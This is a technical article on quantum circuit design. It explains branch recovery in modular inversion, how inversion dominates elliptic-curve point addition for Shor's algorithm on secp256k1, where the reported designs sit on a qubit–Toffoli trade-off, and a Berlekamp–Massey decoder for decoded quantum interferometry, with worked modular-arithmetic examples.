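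### Which branches are worth recovering

For large random inputs, it is reasonable to treat each new g as equally likely to be even or odd. Each time δ returns to 1/2, an average of one halving occurs before an odd g causes a swap. After the swap, δ stays negative for as many rounds as there were halvings. On average, a third of the rounds are therefore swaps, a third are halvings that end with δ at 3/2 or more, and a third start with a negative δ. The circuit has to separate adds from halvings only in the last group. Half of that group are first rounds after a swap and a quarter are second rounds, so comparing single bits identifies the branch in about eleven-twelfths of all rounds.

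That fraction doesn't translate directly into a saving, because the position of w's bits in a depends on m, and m can differ across the parts of a superposition. Reading the right bit therefore takes extra controlled gates. Recording only the difficult branches also adds overhead. About one round in twelve, or roughly 49 of 590, would need a record, but those rounds aren't fixed in advance, so the circuit either reserves a qubit for every round or uses extra gates to pack the records together. Under these rules, a designer might recover every swap, which takes almost no extra resources, and record the adds. Claude's circuit faces the same kind of choice, though its relations and the resources they require may differ.

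Another relation among these numbers clears a whole register. In every round,

f·b − g·a = p

The relation f·b − g·a = p holds after every round. At the start it is p × 1 − x × 0 = p. A swap turns the left side into g·(b − a) − (g − f)·b, which simplifies to f·b − g·a, and the other two branches preserve it as well. After round 4 in the example, the relation is (−1) × (−3) − (−1) × 4 = 7. When g reaches 0, it becomes f·b = p. Since f is 1 or −1, b must be p or −p, with the same sign as f. The circuit can then reset all 256 or so qubits of b to 0 by subtracting a known constant, without reversing the calculation that produced b. The answer remains in a, up to the sign and the factor 2ⁿ.

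The final δ and the sign of f are left over after the last round. δ depends on x, but 590 rounds can move it only within a range that fits in about eleven qubits. Once the circuit has used the inverse, it can clear both by running the rounds in reverse. The scaled coefficient a also keeps doubling in every round after g reaches 0, so the circuit needs spare room for this growth or some way to stop it. Storing the coefficients modulo p keeps them at 256 bits, but then the low bits of a and b no longer identify the branch.

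### What the Lean proof covers

According to 林, the Lean proof in Claude's repository establishes the mathematics of branch recovery and a worst case of 590 rounds. Random tests could not have established that bound because they would almost certainly miss the slowest of nearly 2²⁵⁶ inputs.

The bound also has no simple round-by-round proof, because a divstep does not always make the numbers smaller. For example, an add takes (−1/2, 1, 1) to (1/2, 1, 1), leaving f and g unchanged. A proof has to show that such rounds cannot occur often enough to delay the result beyond round 590.

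The proof does not cover the complete circuit or its resource counts, so the program that turns the formula into gates could still contain mistakes, such as a register that is one qubit too short or a control that acts on the wrong bit. The 590-round theorem also does not apply directly to the finished circuit, which stops after 533 rounds and lets a few slow inputs fail.

*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes reversible arithmetic circuits for P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, and proofs about the circuits themselves. The proofs show that each operation preserves its inputs, adds its result to the intended register and returns flags and scratch qubits to their clean values. The project builds division modulo p from verified circuits for inversion, multiplication and addition, with proven bounds on the resources of the combined circuit. Some of the verified circuits also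 use fewer qubits. Squaring a number, for instance, needs only one copy of the input and one extra qubit, which is 255 fewer qubits than multiplying two separate 256-bit numbers.

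## What branch recovery saves in elliptic-curve point addition

Claude developed its inversion circuit for point addition, the operation that dominates a quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Bitcoin's signatures use a curve called secp256k1, which consists of the pairs (x, y) that satisfy

y² = x³ + 7 (mod p)

together with one extra point that acts as zero. Here p is a 256-bit prime. A fixed rule combines any two points into a third, their sum. A private key is a whole number k, and the matching public key is the point P that results from adding a fixed point G to itself k times. Ordinary computers can quickly calculate P from k but have no practical way to find k from P. Shor's algorithm, a quantum algorithm from 1994, finds k by adding multiples of G and P for a superposition of multipliers.

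*Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* explains that the circuit reads sixteen bits of a multiplier, looks up the matching point in a table of 65,536 precomputed multiples, and adds that point to a running total, instead of adding G one copy at a time. Two 256-bit multipliers would need 32 such additions, but further shortcuts reduce the number to 28. Saving a million Toffoli gates in one point addition therefore saves about 28 million in the whole attack.

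### Where the inversions come from

To add a point A = (x_A, y_A) to a point R = (x_R, y_R), the circuit calculates the slope λ of the line through them and then the coordinates x′ and y′ of the sum:

λ = (y_R − y_A) / (x_R − x_A)
x′ = λ² − x_R − x_A
y′ = λ(x_A − x′) − y_A

The arithmetic is modulo p, so the division means multiplying by a modular inverse. The formulas fail in a few cases, such as R = A, where the slope would be 0/0. These cases almost never occur for random 256-bit points.

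The circuit must replace R with R + A and leave no other data behind. It can do this with two registers, X and Y, that initially hold the coordinates of R. The table shows A = (2, 2) being added to R = (7, 3) on the same curve with p = 11.

| Step | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Start with R | 7 | 3 |
| Subtract the coordinates of A | 5 | 1 |
| Divide Y by X, which gives λ | 5 | 9 |
| Add 3x_A to X and subtract Y² | 7 | 9 |
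| Multiply Y by X | 7 | 8 |
| Subtract y_A from Y, and replace X with x_A − X | 6 | 6 |

The sum is (6, 6), which lies on the curve because 6² and 6³ + 7 both leave remainder 3.

The division needs an inverse, and so does the multiplication, because it overwrites Y with XY. After computing XY, the circuit still holds the old Y. To clear it, the circuit has to recompute Y from XY and X, which is a division.

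In *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) run the inversion circuit forwards and then backwards in each of these two steps. The forward run finds the inverse and the backward run clears the working registers, so one point addition contains four runs. For n-bit numbers, each run takes about 229n² Toffoli gates and the whole addition about 1,051n², so the four runs account for 87% of the gates. At 256 bits, that is about 15 million gates per run and 69 million in total. The gate count for multiplication also grows as n², but inversion has a much larger constant factor, as Pappalardo and colleagues note.

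Inversion also determines the peak number of qubits, and the alternatives to Euclid-style methods take many more gates. Fermat's little theorem gives the inverse of x as x raised to the power p − 2, which involves no branches, but *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) puts this at 10 million Toffoli gates or more per division. Storing coordinates as fractions avoids division. Luo and colleagues' comparison includes a design of this kind with 1,098 qubits, which needs about 295 billion Toffoli gates for a full attack, compared with about 2 billion for their own design.

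### Euclid's algorithm in shared registers

Luo and colleagues set out to use as few qubits as possible. Their circuit runs Euclid's algorithm, which produces a series of remainders r and a matching series of coefficients t. Inverting 5 modulo 13 gives these values:

| | Start | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient | | | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| r | 13 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

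Each new r is the r two places back minus the quotient times the previous r. Each new t follows the same rule with plus in place of minus. The final t is the inverse up to sign. Here it is 5, and the inverse of 5 modulo 13 is −5, which equals 8, since 5 × 8 = 40 = 3 × 13 + 1.

The coefficients make a separate history unnecessary. Dividing the last t by the one before it gives 5/3, or 1 with a remainder, which is the last quotient. The earlier pairs, 3/2 and 2/1, give 1 and 2. The circuit can therefore clear each quotient soon after using it. (If x is more than half of p, the second quotient needs special treatment.)

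The coefficients also need little extra room. For any two neighbouring columns of the table, multiplying diagonally and adding the two products gives p, as in 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13. The coefficients get longer as the remainders get shorter, so a remainder and a coefficient can share one register of about 256 qubits, one at each end.

The boundary between the numbers depends on x, so when x is in superposition, the boundary is in many places at once. Luo and colleagues store the numbers' lengths in small extra registers and use location-controlled arithmetic, which adds or swaps numbers at positions set by these lengths. The design needs many gates despite using so few qubits, because the circuit must include gates for every position a number could occupy and repeat this arithmetic through as many as 1,620 small steps.

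Inversion alone fits in 579 qubits. Point addition needs another 256 for the second coordinate, bringing the total to 835. Luo and colleagues avoid a further 256 by measuring and resetting the old y, which is redundant once the circuit has written y/x into a new register. The circuit uses the freed register for the backward run and later recomputes y briefly to correct the signs that the measurement introduced. The group's previous version, *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), needed 1,333 qubits.

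### Recording the steps and replaying them

Designs that aim for fewer gates keep the history. Khattar, Gidney and others introduced record-and-replay arithmetic, and Schrottenloher adapted it to point addition in June 2026. The circuit first runs a greatest-common-divisor calculation on a pair (u, v) that starts as (p, x), and records the decisions in a transcript. In each round it does the following:

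1. If v is odd and smaller than u, it swaps u and v.
2. If v was odd at the start of the round, it subtracts u from v.
3. It halves v, which is now even.

Two bits record whether v was odd and whether a swap occurred. The pair ends at (1, 0). The circuit then replays the same decisions, modulo p, on a second pair that starts at (0, y) and ends at (y/x, 0). The table shows the division of 3 by 5 modulo 13.

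| Round | Decision | Recorded pair | Replayed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (13, 5) | (0, 3) |
| 1 | Swap, subtract, halve | (5, 4) | (3, 5) |
| 2 | Halve | (5, 2) | (3, 9) |
| 3 | Halve | (5, 1) | (3, 11) |
| 4 | Swap, subtract, halve | (1, 2) | (11, 9) |
| 5 | Halve | (1, 1) | (11, 11) |
| 6 | Subtract, halve | (1, 0) | (11, 0) |

The answer is 11, because 11 × 5 = 55, which is 3 modulo 13. The recorded steps turn (13, 5), which is the same as (0, 5) modulo 13, into (1, 0). Swaps, subtractions and halvings all preserve multiples, so the same steps turn (0, 5m) into (m, 0) for any m. Replaying them backwards turns (m, 0) into (0, 5m), which is the multiplication that point addition also needs. After the replay, the circuit reverses the recording phase to clear the transcript.

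The method saves gates because the recording phase handles only u and v, which get shorter as it proceeds, without carrying the coefficients at the same time. But the transcript takes a lot of room. Participants in ECDSA.Fail, the public circuit-design challenge, compressed it by merging rounds into 261 larger steps with five possible decisions each. Three steps have 125 combinations, which fit in seven bits, so the whole transcript takes 609 qubits, more than half of the circuit's 1,151. The two replayed registers take another 512, for a combined 1,121.

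Another ECDSA.Fail design, called ping-pong, updates u and v in a fixed alternating order and records only whether each round adds or subtracts. This avoids comparisons and swaps, though the design has a longer transcript. In a controlled comparison, it used about 340,000 fewer Toffoli gates but 171 more qubits.

Claude's circuit recovers some branches from the remaining values and records the others, so it lies between the record-and-replay designs and Luo and colleagues' design.

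### Five designs on a trade-off frontier

According to 林, one of Claude's circuits performs a complete 256-bit point addition, including cleanup, with 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and 935 qubits. The table lists it alongside four designs from other groups.

Luo and colleagues list the gate-saving version of Schrottenloher's design by its total for a full attack, about 58 million Toffoli gates. Excluding the table look-ups and dividing by 28 additions gives about 1.9 million Toffoli gates per addition. Google published upper bounds for two circuits but kept the circuits secret. It provided a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a circuit meets a bound without revealing the circuit. The security company Trail of Bits lists both bounds in *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1*, a collection of open circuits for the same task.

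| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | about 69 million | 58 billion |
| Claude | 935 | 4.0 million | 3.7 billion |
| Google, fewer qubits | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 million | at most 3.2 billion |
| Google, fewer gates | at most 1,425 | at most 2.1 million | at most 3.0 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | about 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |

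Each row has more qubits and fewer gates than the one above it. The designs therefore form a trade-off frontier, where switching from one to another improves one count and worsens the other. The best choice depends on how many logical qubits the machine has. With 900, only Luo and colleagues' design fits. With 1,000, Claude's also fits and cuts the gate count from 69 million to 4 million. With 1,500, Schrottenloher's fits too and halves Claude's gate count.

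Claude's circuit uses 17 times fewer gates than Luo and colleagues' design, but 12% more qubits. It also meets a looser standard of correctness, since it may fail on up to one test input in 5,000, while Luo and colleagues' circuit works for every nonzero number it has to invert. Compared with Schrottenloher's design, Claude's uses 35% fewer qubits but about 2.1 times as many gates, so the product of the two is about 36% higher. Claude was trying to minimize this product, and by that measure Schrottenloher's circuit is better.

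林 reports that the task's documentation lists designs with fewer gates and designs with fewer qubits. A single improvement factor would depend almost entirely on which design was used for comparison, so 林 names neither a single baseline nor an overall factor. Gu and colleagues claim a substantially better trade-off between gates and qubits for modular inversion. Their claim is about the best achievable combinations of gate and qubit counts.

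These totals do not isolate the effect of branch recovery, since the circuits also differ in their arithmetic and in how often they may fail. Still, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* gives a reason to expect the pattern in the table. It puts several methods that keep no transcript, including divsteps, at 1.3 to 4.4 times the cost per pass. It also argues that compressing or recomputing a transcript leaves the product of qubits and Toffoli gates roughly flat. If that is right, branch recovery mainly helps fit point addition into a smaller machine. It would probably not lower this product by much, and in Claude's circuit the product is no lower than in the best transcript designs.

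### The 893-qubit circuit from ECDSA.Fail

Others were already improving point-addition circuits when Claude's result appeared. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge in which more than a hundred participants, working with AI agents, made over 400 accepted improvements to a circuit for secp256k1. The challenge uses the same score as Claude's search. Its starting circuit scored 10.75 billion, with 2,715 qubits and 3.96 million gates. By 26 July 2026 the best circuit scored 1.50 billion, with 1,151 qubits and 1.30 million gates. The ping-pong method later reduced the score to 1.26 billion, with 1,321 qubits and 953,000 gates. That is a third of the score of Claude's circuit.

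These circuits still used more qubits than Claude's. But on 14 October 2026, a day before Gu and colleagues posted their paper, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described a circuit from the challenge with 893 qubits. The paper reports a Toffoli count within Google's published bound. Google's bounds are 2.7 million for the version with fewer qubits and 2.1 million for the other, so the circuit uses at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates whichever bound applies. On these reported figures, it uses at least 32% fewer Toffoli gates and 42 fewer qubits than Claude's circuit, and the product of its qubit and gate counts is at most about 2.4 billion.

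The two sets of numbers may measure slightly different things. ECDSA.Fail circuits add a point that is given in advance as ordinary data, whereas Shor's algorithm has to look the point up in a table in superposition. When Long and colleagues adapted the 1,151-qubit circuit to do this, it needed 30% more gates and 11 more qubits. Similar increases would bring the 893-qubit circuit to about 904 qubits and at most 3.5 million gates, both still below the counts for Claude's circuit.

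How the gates are counted is a larger uncertainty. ECDSA.Fail reports the average number of Toffoli gates executed per run. Some gates run only after certain measurement outcomes, so a count of every gate in the circuit would be higher. The challenge's official test also uses fewer inputs, 9,024 compared with 100,000 for Claude's circuit. It generates those inputs from the circuit's own description, so a participant could change them by adding operations that have no effect, and repeat this until a favourable set came up. The advantage in qubits is therefore more certain than the advantage in gates.

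Long and colleagues report two other entries, one with 825 qubits and a later one with 813, both below Luo and colleagues' 835.

### Seven improved tasks or eight

Point addition also explains why the two official accounts of Claude's work differ. Anthropic introduces all eight tasks together and says, without making an exception, that Claude "found designs that improve on the best published circuits". Gu and colleagues claim lower gate and qubit counts for every task except modular inversion.

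The count of seven is more accurate. The two accounts agree only if any new point on the frontier counts as an improvement. Claude's circuit was a new point relative to the designs of Luo and colleagues, Google and Schrottenloher, since none of them had both fewer qubits and fewer gates. But on a combined measure of qubits and gates, Schrottenloher's design had been ahead since June and several ECDSA.Fail circuits since the summer. By the time Anthropic published its post on 16 October, the 893-qubit circuit had probably taken Claude's off the frontier as well.

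## Replacing Euclid's algorithm in a quantum error-correcting decoder

Euclid's algorithm was also the most resource-intensive part of another of Claude's eight tasks, building the decoder inside decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), the quantum optimization algorithm. Here it was applied to polynomials instead of whole numbers. The earlier decoder took about 5.1 million Toffoli gates. Claude's takes about 440,000 and uses slightly fewer qubits, which reduces the combined gate and qubit requirements by a factor of about 12. Much of the reduction came from replacing Euclid's algorithm with the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, another classical method for the same job.

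### Why an optimization algorithm needs a decoder

The baseline for this task probably comes from *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues at Google, 2025), which applies DQI to a problem called optimal polynomial intersection. Given a list of points and a set of allowed values for each point, the goal is to find a polynomial of limited degree that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. The paper's smaller instance has 4,095 points, a polynomial with 70 coefficients, and 2,016 allowed values out of a possible 4,096 at each point.

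The numbers here are elements of a finite field, a finite number system that allows division by anything except zero. This field has 4,096 elements, each a string of 12 bits. Adding two elements is a bitwise XOR, which takes no Toffoli gates, but multiplication requires them. The worked examples below use the integers modulo 7, which also form a finite field.

A random polynomial takes an allowed value at about 49% of the points. Choosing 70 points and fitting a polynomial through an allowed value at each raises this only to about 50%. For DQI, the expected fraction depends on how many errors ℓ the decoder can correct:

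(√((ℓ/m)(1 − r/q)) + √((1 − ℓ/m)(r/q)))²

m is the number of points, r is the number of allowed values at each point, and q is the size of the field. With ℓ = 0, the formula gives r/q, or 49%, the same as guessing. With 70 coefficients, the decoder can correct 35 errors, and the formula gives about 58%. Khattar and colleagues estimate that known classical methods would need more than 10²³ trials to solve the instance.

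The "errors" do not come from faulty hardware. The circuit creates them on purpose:

1. It prepares a superposition of error patterns. Each pattern e assigns a field element e_y to every point y, and at most 35 of these are nonzero. The amplitudes depend on the allowed sets.
2. It computes 70 check values, called syndromes, from each pattern.
3. It clears the pattern, using only the syndromes.
4. It applies a Fourier transform to the syndromes and measures them. The result is a list of 70 coefficients, with the odds tilted towards polynomials that satisfy many constraints.

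The transform in step 4 relies on interference between different syndromes. A leftover error pattern would prevent that interference, so the circuit has to uncompute it. This is possible because no two patterns of at most 35 errors have the same 70 syndromes. To work out the pattern from the syndromes, the circuit has to do the job of a Reed–Solomon decoder. Reed–Solomon codes protect stored or transmitted data, and a receiver uses the syndromes to find which symbols have changed.

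Other versions of DQI need the same kind of decoder. *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (2026) groups the symbols of the code into blocks. If the errors are confined to few enough blocks, there are fewer of them than half the code's minimum distance, which is the smallest number of positions in which two valid messages differ. A conventional Reed–Solomon decoder can therefore correct them, provided the circuit can run that decoder on a superposition.

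### From syndromes to an error locator

For an error pattern e, the syndromes are

s_k = Σ e_y · yᵏ, for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1

where the sum runs over all points y and n is the number of coefficients in the polynomial. Suppose that n is 2 and the only error, modulo 7, has the value 6 and is at the point 3. Then s₀ is 6, and s₁ is 6 × 3 = 18, which is 4 modulo 7. The decoder receives only 6 and 4. Dividing the second by the first recovers the position. The inverse of 6 is 6, because 36 leaves remainder 1, so 4/6 = 4 × 6 = 24, which is 3.

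With several errors, a single division is not enough, because every syndrome mixes contributions from all of them. The decoder instead looks for an error-locating polynomial. If the errors are at points a₁, a₂ and so on, this polynomial is

Λ(z) = (1 − a₁z)(1 − a₂z)…

For the single error at 3, it is 1 − 3z. Writing Λ₁, Λ₂, …, Λ_L for the coefficients after the leading 1, where L is the number of errors, every syndrome from s_L onwards satisfies

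s_k + Λ₁·s_{k−1} + … + Λ_L·s_{k−L} = 0

With one error this reduces to s₁ − 3s₀ = 0. Finding the error locations therefore means finding the shortest rule that predicts each syndrome from the ones before it.

Once the decoder has Λ, it can check whether Λ(1/a) is 0 for each point a. In a field of 12-bit strings, multiplying by a known constant takes only controlled-NOT gates, so evaluating Λ at a fixed point requires no Toffoli gates. The decoder then solves linear equations to find the error values. *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2024), the original DQI paper, identifies the search for the prediction rule as the most resource-intensive step of Berlekamp–Massey decoding.

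### Where Euclid's algorithm loses time

According to *Reed–Solomon error correction*, Elwyn Berlekamp and James Massey developed their decoder in 1969, and Yasuo Sugiyama developed one based on the extended Euclidean algorithm in 1975. Sugiyama's method puts the syndromes into a polynomial S(z) = s₀ + s₁z + … and runs Euclid's algorithm on zⁿ and S(z). It also keeps track of coefficient polynomials, just as the integer version keeps track of coefficients to find an inverse. It stops when the degree of the remainder falls below n/2, at which point the latest coefficient polynomial is a multiple of Λ.

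For the syndromes 6 and 4, the algorithm divides z² by 4z + 6 modulo 7. The quotient is 2z + 4 and the remainder is 4. Negating the quotient gives the coefficient polynomial, 3 + 5z. Dividing it by 3 gives 1 + 4z, which is 1 − 3z modulo 7.

With more errors, the quotients can vary in size. The table shows two error patterns with four syndromes each. Both have errors at points 1 and 2 and differ only in the value of the second error.

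| Error values | Syndromes | Quotients | Final coefficient polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 3, 5, 2 | 4z + 4, then 3z + 3 | 6 + 3z + 5z² |
| 1 and 6 | 0, 6, 4, 0 | 2z² + 4z + 1 | 6 + 3z + 5z² |

The final polynomial is the same in both rows, 6(1 − z)(1 − 2z). The first pattern requires two short divisions, while the second requires one longer division because its last syndrome is 0 and S(z) starts at a lower power.

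An ordinary program finds the leading coefficient, lines up the two polynomials and divides. A quantum circuit may hold two error patterns in superposition, with the leading coefficient in a different place in each, so the distance it must shift a polynomial to line the two up depends on the data. A register holding 70 coefficients of 12 bits each has 840 qubits. The simplest circuit for shifting it by up to 70 places has seven layers, which move the contents by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 places if the corresponding bit of the distance is 1. Each layer needs about 840 controlled swaps, and each swap takes one Toffoli gate, so the shift takes about 5,900 Toffoli gates, compared with 144 for multiplying two field elements by the schoolbook method.

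The circuit can instead break the divisions into small steps that each move the polynomials by at most one place. Each step then takes less computation, but it must include controlled gates for moving, dividing and subtracting, and the circuit must have enough steps for the slowest input. Khattar and colleagues prove a bound on the number of iterations for their version.

At each stage, the degrees of the newest coefficient polynomial and the previous remainder add up to n, so the two polynomials can share a register, like the integers in Luo and colleagues' point-addition circuit. Two such registers hold about 2n field elements, which agrees with the leading memory requirement that Khattar and colleagues report for their Euclid circuit, 2nb qubits for n coefficients of b bits. With n = 70 and b = 12, that is 1,680 of the 1,885 qubits in the whole algorithm. Sharing registers adds more controls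 because, as in point addition, the circuit needs extra gates to find the boundary between the two values, which depends on the data.

### The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm

Berlekamp and Massey's method reads the syndromes one at a time and corrects its prediction rule whenever it fails. It keeps the current polynomial Λ and its length L, along with a helper polynomial B and a number b. At the start, Λ, B and b are all 1, and L is 0. For each syndrome s_k, it does the following:

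1. It calculates the discrepancy, which is the amount by which the current rule gets s_k wrong: d = s_k + Λ₁·s_{k−1} + … + Λ_L·s_{k−L}.
2. It multiplies B by z.
3. It replaces Λ with Λ − (d/b)·B.
4. If d is not 0 and 2L is at most k, it puts the old Λ into B, sets b to d, and changes L to k + 1 − L.

The helper B is an earlier version of Λ that made a wrong prediction, and b is the size of that mistake. Multiplying B by z in each round keeps the mistake lined up with the current syndrome. Subtracting d/b times B therefore cancels the new mistake without changing the predictions that were already right. The length update in step 4 applies when Λ is too short to be repaired. If a rule of length L predicts every syndrome before s_k but gets s_k wrong, any rule that predicts all of them, including s_k, must have length at least k + 1 − L.

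For the syndromes 6 and 4 modulo 7, the first discrepancy is 6. Λ becomes 1 − 6z = 1 + z, L becomes 1, the helper is 1 again, and b is 6. With this Λ, the predicted next syndrome is −6 = 1, but the actual one is 4, so the discrepancy is 3. Dividing 3 by 6 gives 4, and Λ becomes 1 + z − 4z = 1 − 3z. The length stays at 1 because 2L = 2 is greater than k = 1. The locator is again 3.

The next table runs the algorithm on the two patterns that gave Euclid's algorithm quotients of different sizes.

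| Syndrome read | Values 1, 1: d | Λ | L | Values 1, 6: d | Λ | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 1 + 5z | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| s₁ | 6 | 1 + 2z | 1 | 6 | 1 + z² | 2 |
| s₂ | 4 | 1 + 2z + 5z² | 2 | 4 | 1 + 4z + z² | 2 |
| s₃ | 6 | 1 + 4z + 2z² | 2 | 1 | 1 + 4z + 2z² | 2 |

Both patterns take exactly four rounds, one per syndrome. In the 70-coefficient instance, every input takes 70 rounds. Antipov says the algorithm suits a quantum circuit better than Euclid's because the number of rounds is fixed.

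Multiplying by z in step 2 moves every coefficient of B by one place, whatever the input. This fixed shift needs no gates, because the program that generates the circuit can treat each qubit as belonging to the next place. Step 3 needs no special case for a correct prediction, since a discrepancy of 0 leaves Λ unchanged.

Whether to save the old Λ in B still depends on the data, but for most inputs these decisions follow a sequence that the designer knows in advance. As long as each discrepancy that could trigger a length change is nonzero, and the error pattern contains enough errors, L rises by 1 in every other round. The first error pattern in the table behaves this way, with lengths 1, 1, 2 and 2. The second starts with a discrepancy of 0, and L then jumps by 2. A circuit built around the usual sequence can exchange Λ and B by relabelling qubits in fixed rounds, and needs extra circuitry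 only for exceptions. Claude's circuit sets aside just 19 qubits for exceptional intermediate values.

### Making the algorithm reversible

Claude was not the first to put Berlekamp–Massey into DQI. *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* already gave a reversible version for n syndromes and at most ℓ errors, in a field of q elements. It points out that a direct conversion of the ordinary algorithm could add enough overhead to undermine DQI as a whole. Its redesigned version takes on the order of n·ℓ field multiplications and

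2(n + ℓ)·⌈log₂ q⌉ + n + log₂ ℓ

qubits, where ⌈log₂ q⌉ is the number of bits in a field element. One arrangement that accounts for this total stores n syndromes, n discrepancies and ℓ coefficients each for Λ and B, plus one branch qubit per round and a counter for L.

For 70 syndromes, 35 errors and 12-bit elements, the formula gives about 2,600 qubits, more than the 1,885 in Khattar and colleagues' whole algorithm. So replacing Euclid's algorithm with the original DQI paper's version of Berlekamp–Massey would have made the memory problem worse. Claude's decoder uses slightly fewer qubits than the Euclid design, so it also needed a much more compact layout.

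Antipov reports that Claude made further changes after switching algorithms, but describes only the small store for exceptional values and gives no separate figure for what the others saved. The calculations below use the algebra of Berlekamp–Massey to show where a reversible circuit can be made smaller, but they do not describe Claude's circuit.

Step 3 divides by b. Decoders for ordinary hardware can avoid this by replacing Λ with b·Λ − d·B, which multiplies the whole polynomial by a constant and doesn't change its roots. In the example, the second round would give 6(1 + z) − 3z = 6 + 3z, which is 6 times 1 − 3z. But on a quantum computer, the circuit must also clear the old Λ, and recovering it from the new one requires dividing by b, so the division moves into the uncomputation, as it does in the multiplication step of point addition. An advantage of the original update, Λ − (d/b)·B,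 is that the circuit can undo it by adding (d/b)·B back.

Divisions take too few Toffoli gates in this field to account for a twelvefold saving. A circuit can invert a 12-bit element with five multiplications and some squarings, and the squarings take no Toffoli gates. At 144 Toffoli gates per multiplication, one inverse takes 720. In the usual pattern b changes 35 times, so all the inverses in one pass would take about 25,000. Even if the circuit had to compute each inverse twice, the total would be around 1% of the old decoder's 5.1 million Toffoli gates.

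**Stored discrepancies.** After step 3, the new rule predicts s_k correctly, so running the prediction again gives 0 instead of the old discrepancy d. If the circuit keeps every discrepancy until it runs the decoder backwards, the 70 discrepancies take up 840 qubits. Once the decoder has the completed rule Λ, however, the first 35 syndromes determine the remaining 35. In the one-error example, the circuit can clear the second syndrome by subtracting 3 × 6, which equals 4, and restore it later by adding the same product. In the full instance, this would free 420 qubits and take about 1,200 multiplications in each direction. It would not lower the peak by itself, because the syndromes become redundant only once the rule is complete, but a circuit could use the freed qubits in the later stages of decoding.

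After the algorithm has read k + 1 syndromes, the length L of Λ and the space that B needs add up to k + 1. The two polynomials can therefore share space for 70 coefficients instead of each reserving its maximum length. The Euclid design shares registers in a similar way, but here, in the usual pattern, the boundary between Λ and B is in the same place for every input in a given round, so the circuit can fix it in advance and needs no gates to locate it.

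### How much the new decoder saves

The earlier decoder's count of 5.1 million Toffoli gates seems to be for the 70-coefficient instance, for which Khattar and colleagues report 5.72 million gates per complete run of DQI. If so, the decoder accounts for about 89% of the gates. Their larger instance, with 90 coefficients, uses 2,366 qubits and about 7.5 million Toffoli gates per run, but needs an average of 1.3 runs to find a good enough polynomial, compared with 17 for the smaller instance.

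A rough count of the unavoidable arithmetic helps explain the saving. In the usual pattern, Λ has about k/2 coefficients when the algorithm reads s_k. The algorithm uses each of them once to calculate the discrepancy and updates about as many, so a full pass takes roughly 2,400 field multiplications, or about 350,000 Toffoli gates with schoolbook multiplication. Claude's total of 440,000 is close to this estimate, but the comparison is loose because faster multiplication methods would lower the estimate and running the decoder backwards to clear its working registers would raise it.

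The earlier decoder's 5.1 million gates would be enough for about 35,000 multiplications. Euclid's algorithm needs far fewer on the same syndromes if a program can skip the unused parts of each register. Most of the extra gates therefore probably go to controls, operations on parts of registers that are empty for most inputs, and additional steps for the slowest inputs. The saving in gates most likely came from switching algorithms, while the compact layout kept the switch from adding qubits. Antipov says the roughly twelvefold cut was in the part of the decoder that used the most gates, so the other parts may have improved less.

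Cutting the decoder from 5.1 million Toffoli gates to 440,000 would reduce one run of DQI from 5.72 million to about 1.06 million, a factor of 5.4. Over 17 runs, the total would fall from about 97 million to 18 million. The other steps in DQI take about 620,000 gates, which is about an eighth of what the original decoder used but more than Claude's decoder uses.

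## Saving memory by letting rare inputs fail

The new decoder needs fewer qubits than the old one partly because it doesn't work on every input. Gu and colleagues point out that when a small error rate is acceptable, designers can sometimes leave out parts of a circuit that only rare inputs need. Since a circuit uses the same qubits and gates for every input, each omission saves resources on every run.

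These savings come from shortcuts that are correct only for common inputs, so a designer has to know how often the other inputs occur. Branch recovery, by contrast, uses an identity that holds for every input.

### One exceptional value in the decoder

In the 70-coefficient instance of DQI, the decoder's prediction rule normally grows in 35 of the 70 rounds. An input that breaks this pattern can produce intermediate values that don't fit in the regular layout. Antipov reports that Claude ran 403 million simulations and found that storing one exceptional value is almost always enough. The circuit reserves 19 qubits for it, while a worst-case design would need hundreds. About one run in 10,000 needs more room and fails, which the task allows.

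A rough calculation shows why a single store might be enough. An exception probably occurs when the discrepancy is 0 in a round where the rule should grow. A random element of a field with 4,096 elements is 0 once in 4,096 times. If this can happen in any of the 35 rounds where the rule normally grows, about one run in 28,000 has two or more exceptions. If it can happen in all 70 rounds, about one run in 7,000 does. The reported rate lies between the two. Removing the store would save only 19 more qubits, and about one run in 60 to 120 would fail.

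The store may have determined whether the decoder improved on the old Euclid-based design in both resources. A separate 12-bit slot for each of the 35 growth rounds would take 420 qubits. Claude's decoder uses only slightly fewer qubits than the old design, so with a few hundred more it would have used more than the old design did.

If one simulation in 10,000 fails, 403 million simulations contain about 40,000 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 1% of its true value. That precision applies only to the kind of input Claude simulated. In DQI, the amplitudes of the error patterns depend on the allowed values at each point, so the simulations must sample patterns with matching probabilities.

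### Stopping modular inversion after 533 rounds

Claude's point-addition circuit applies the same idea to running time. The proved worst case for divsteps is 590 rounds, but 林 reports that the circuit runs only 533 and counts inputs that need more among the permitted failures.

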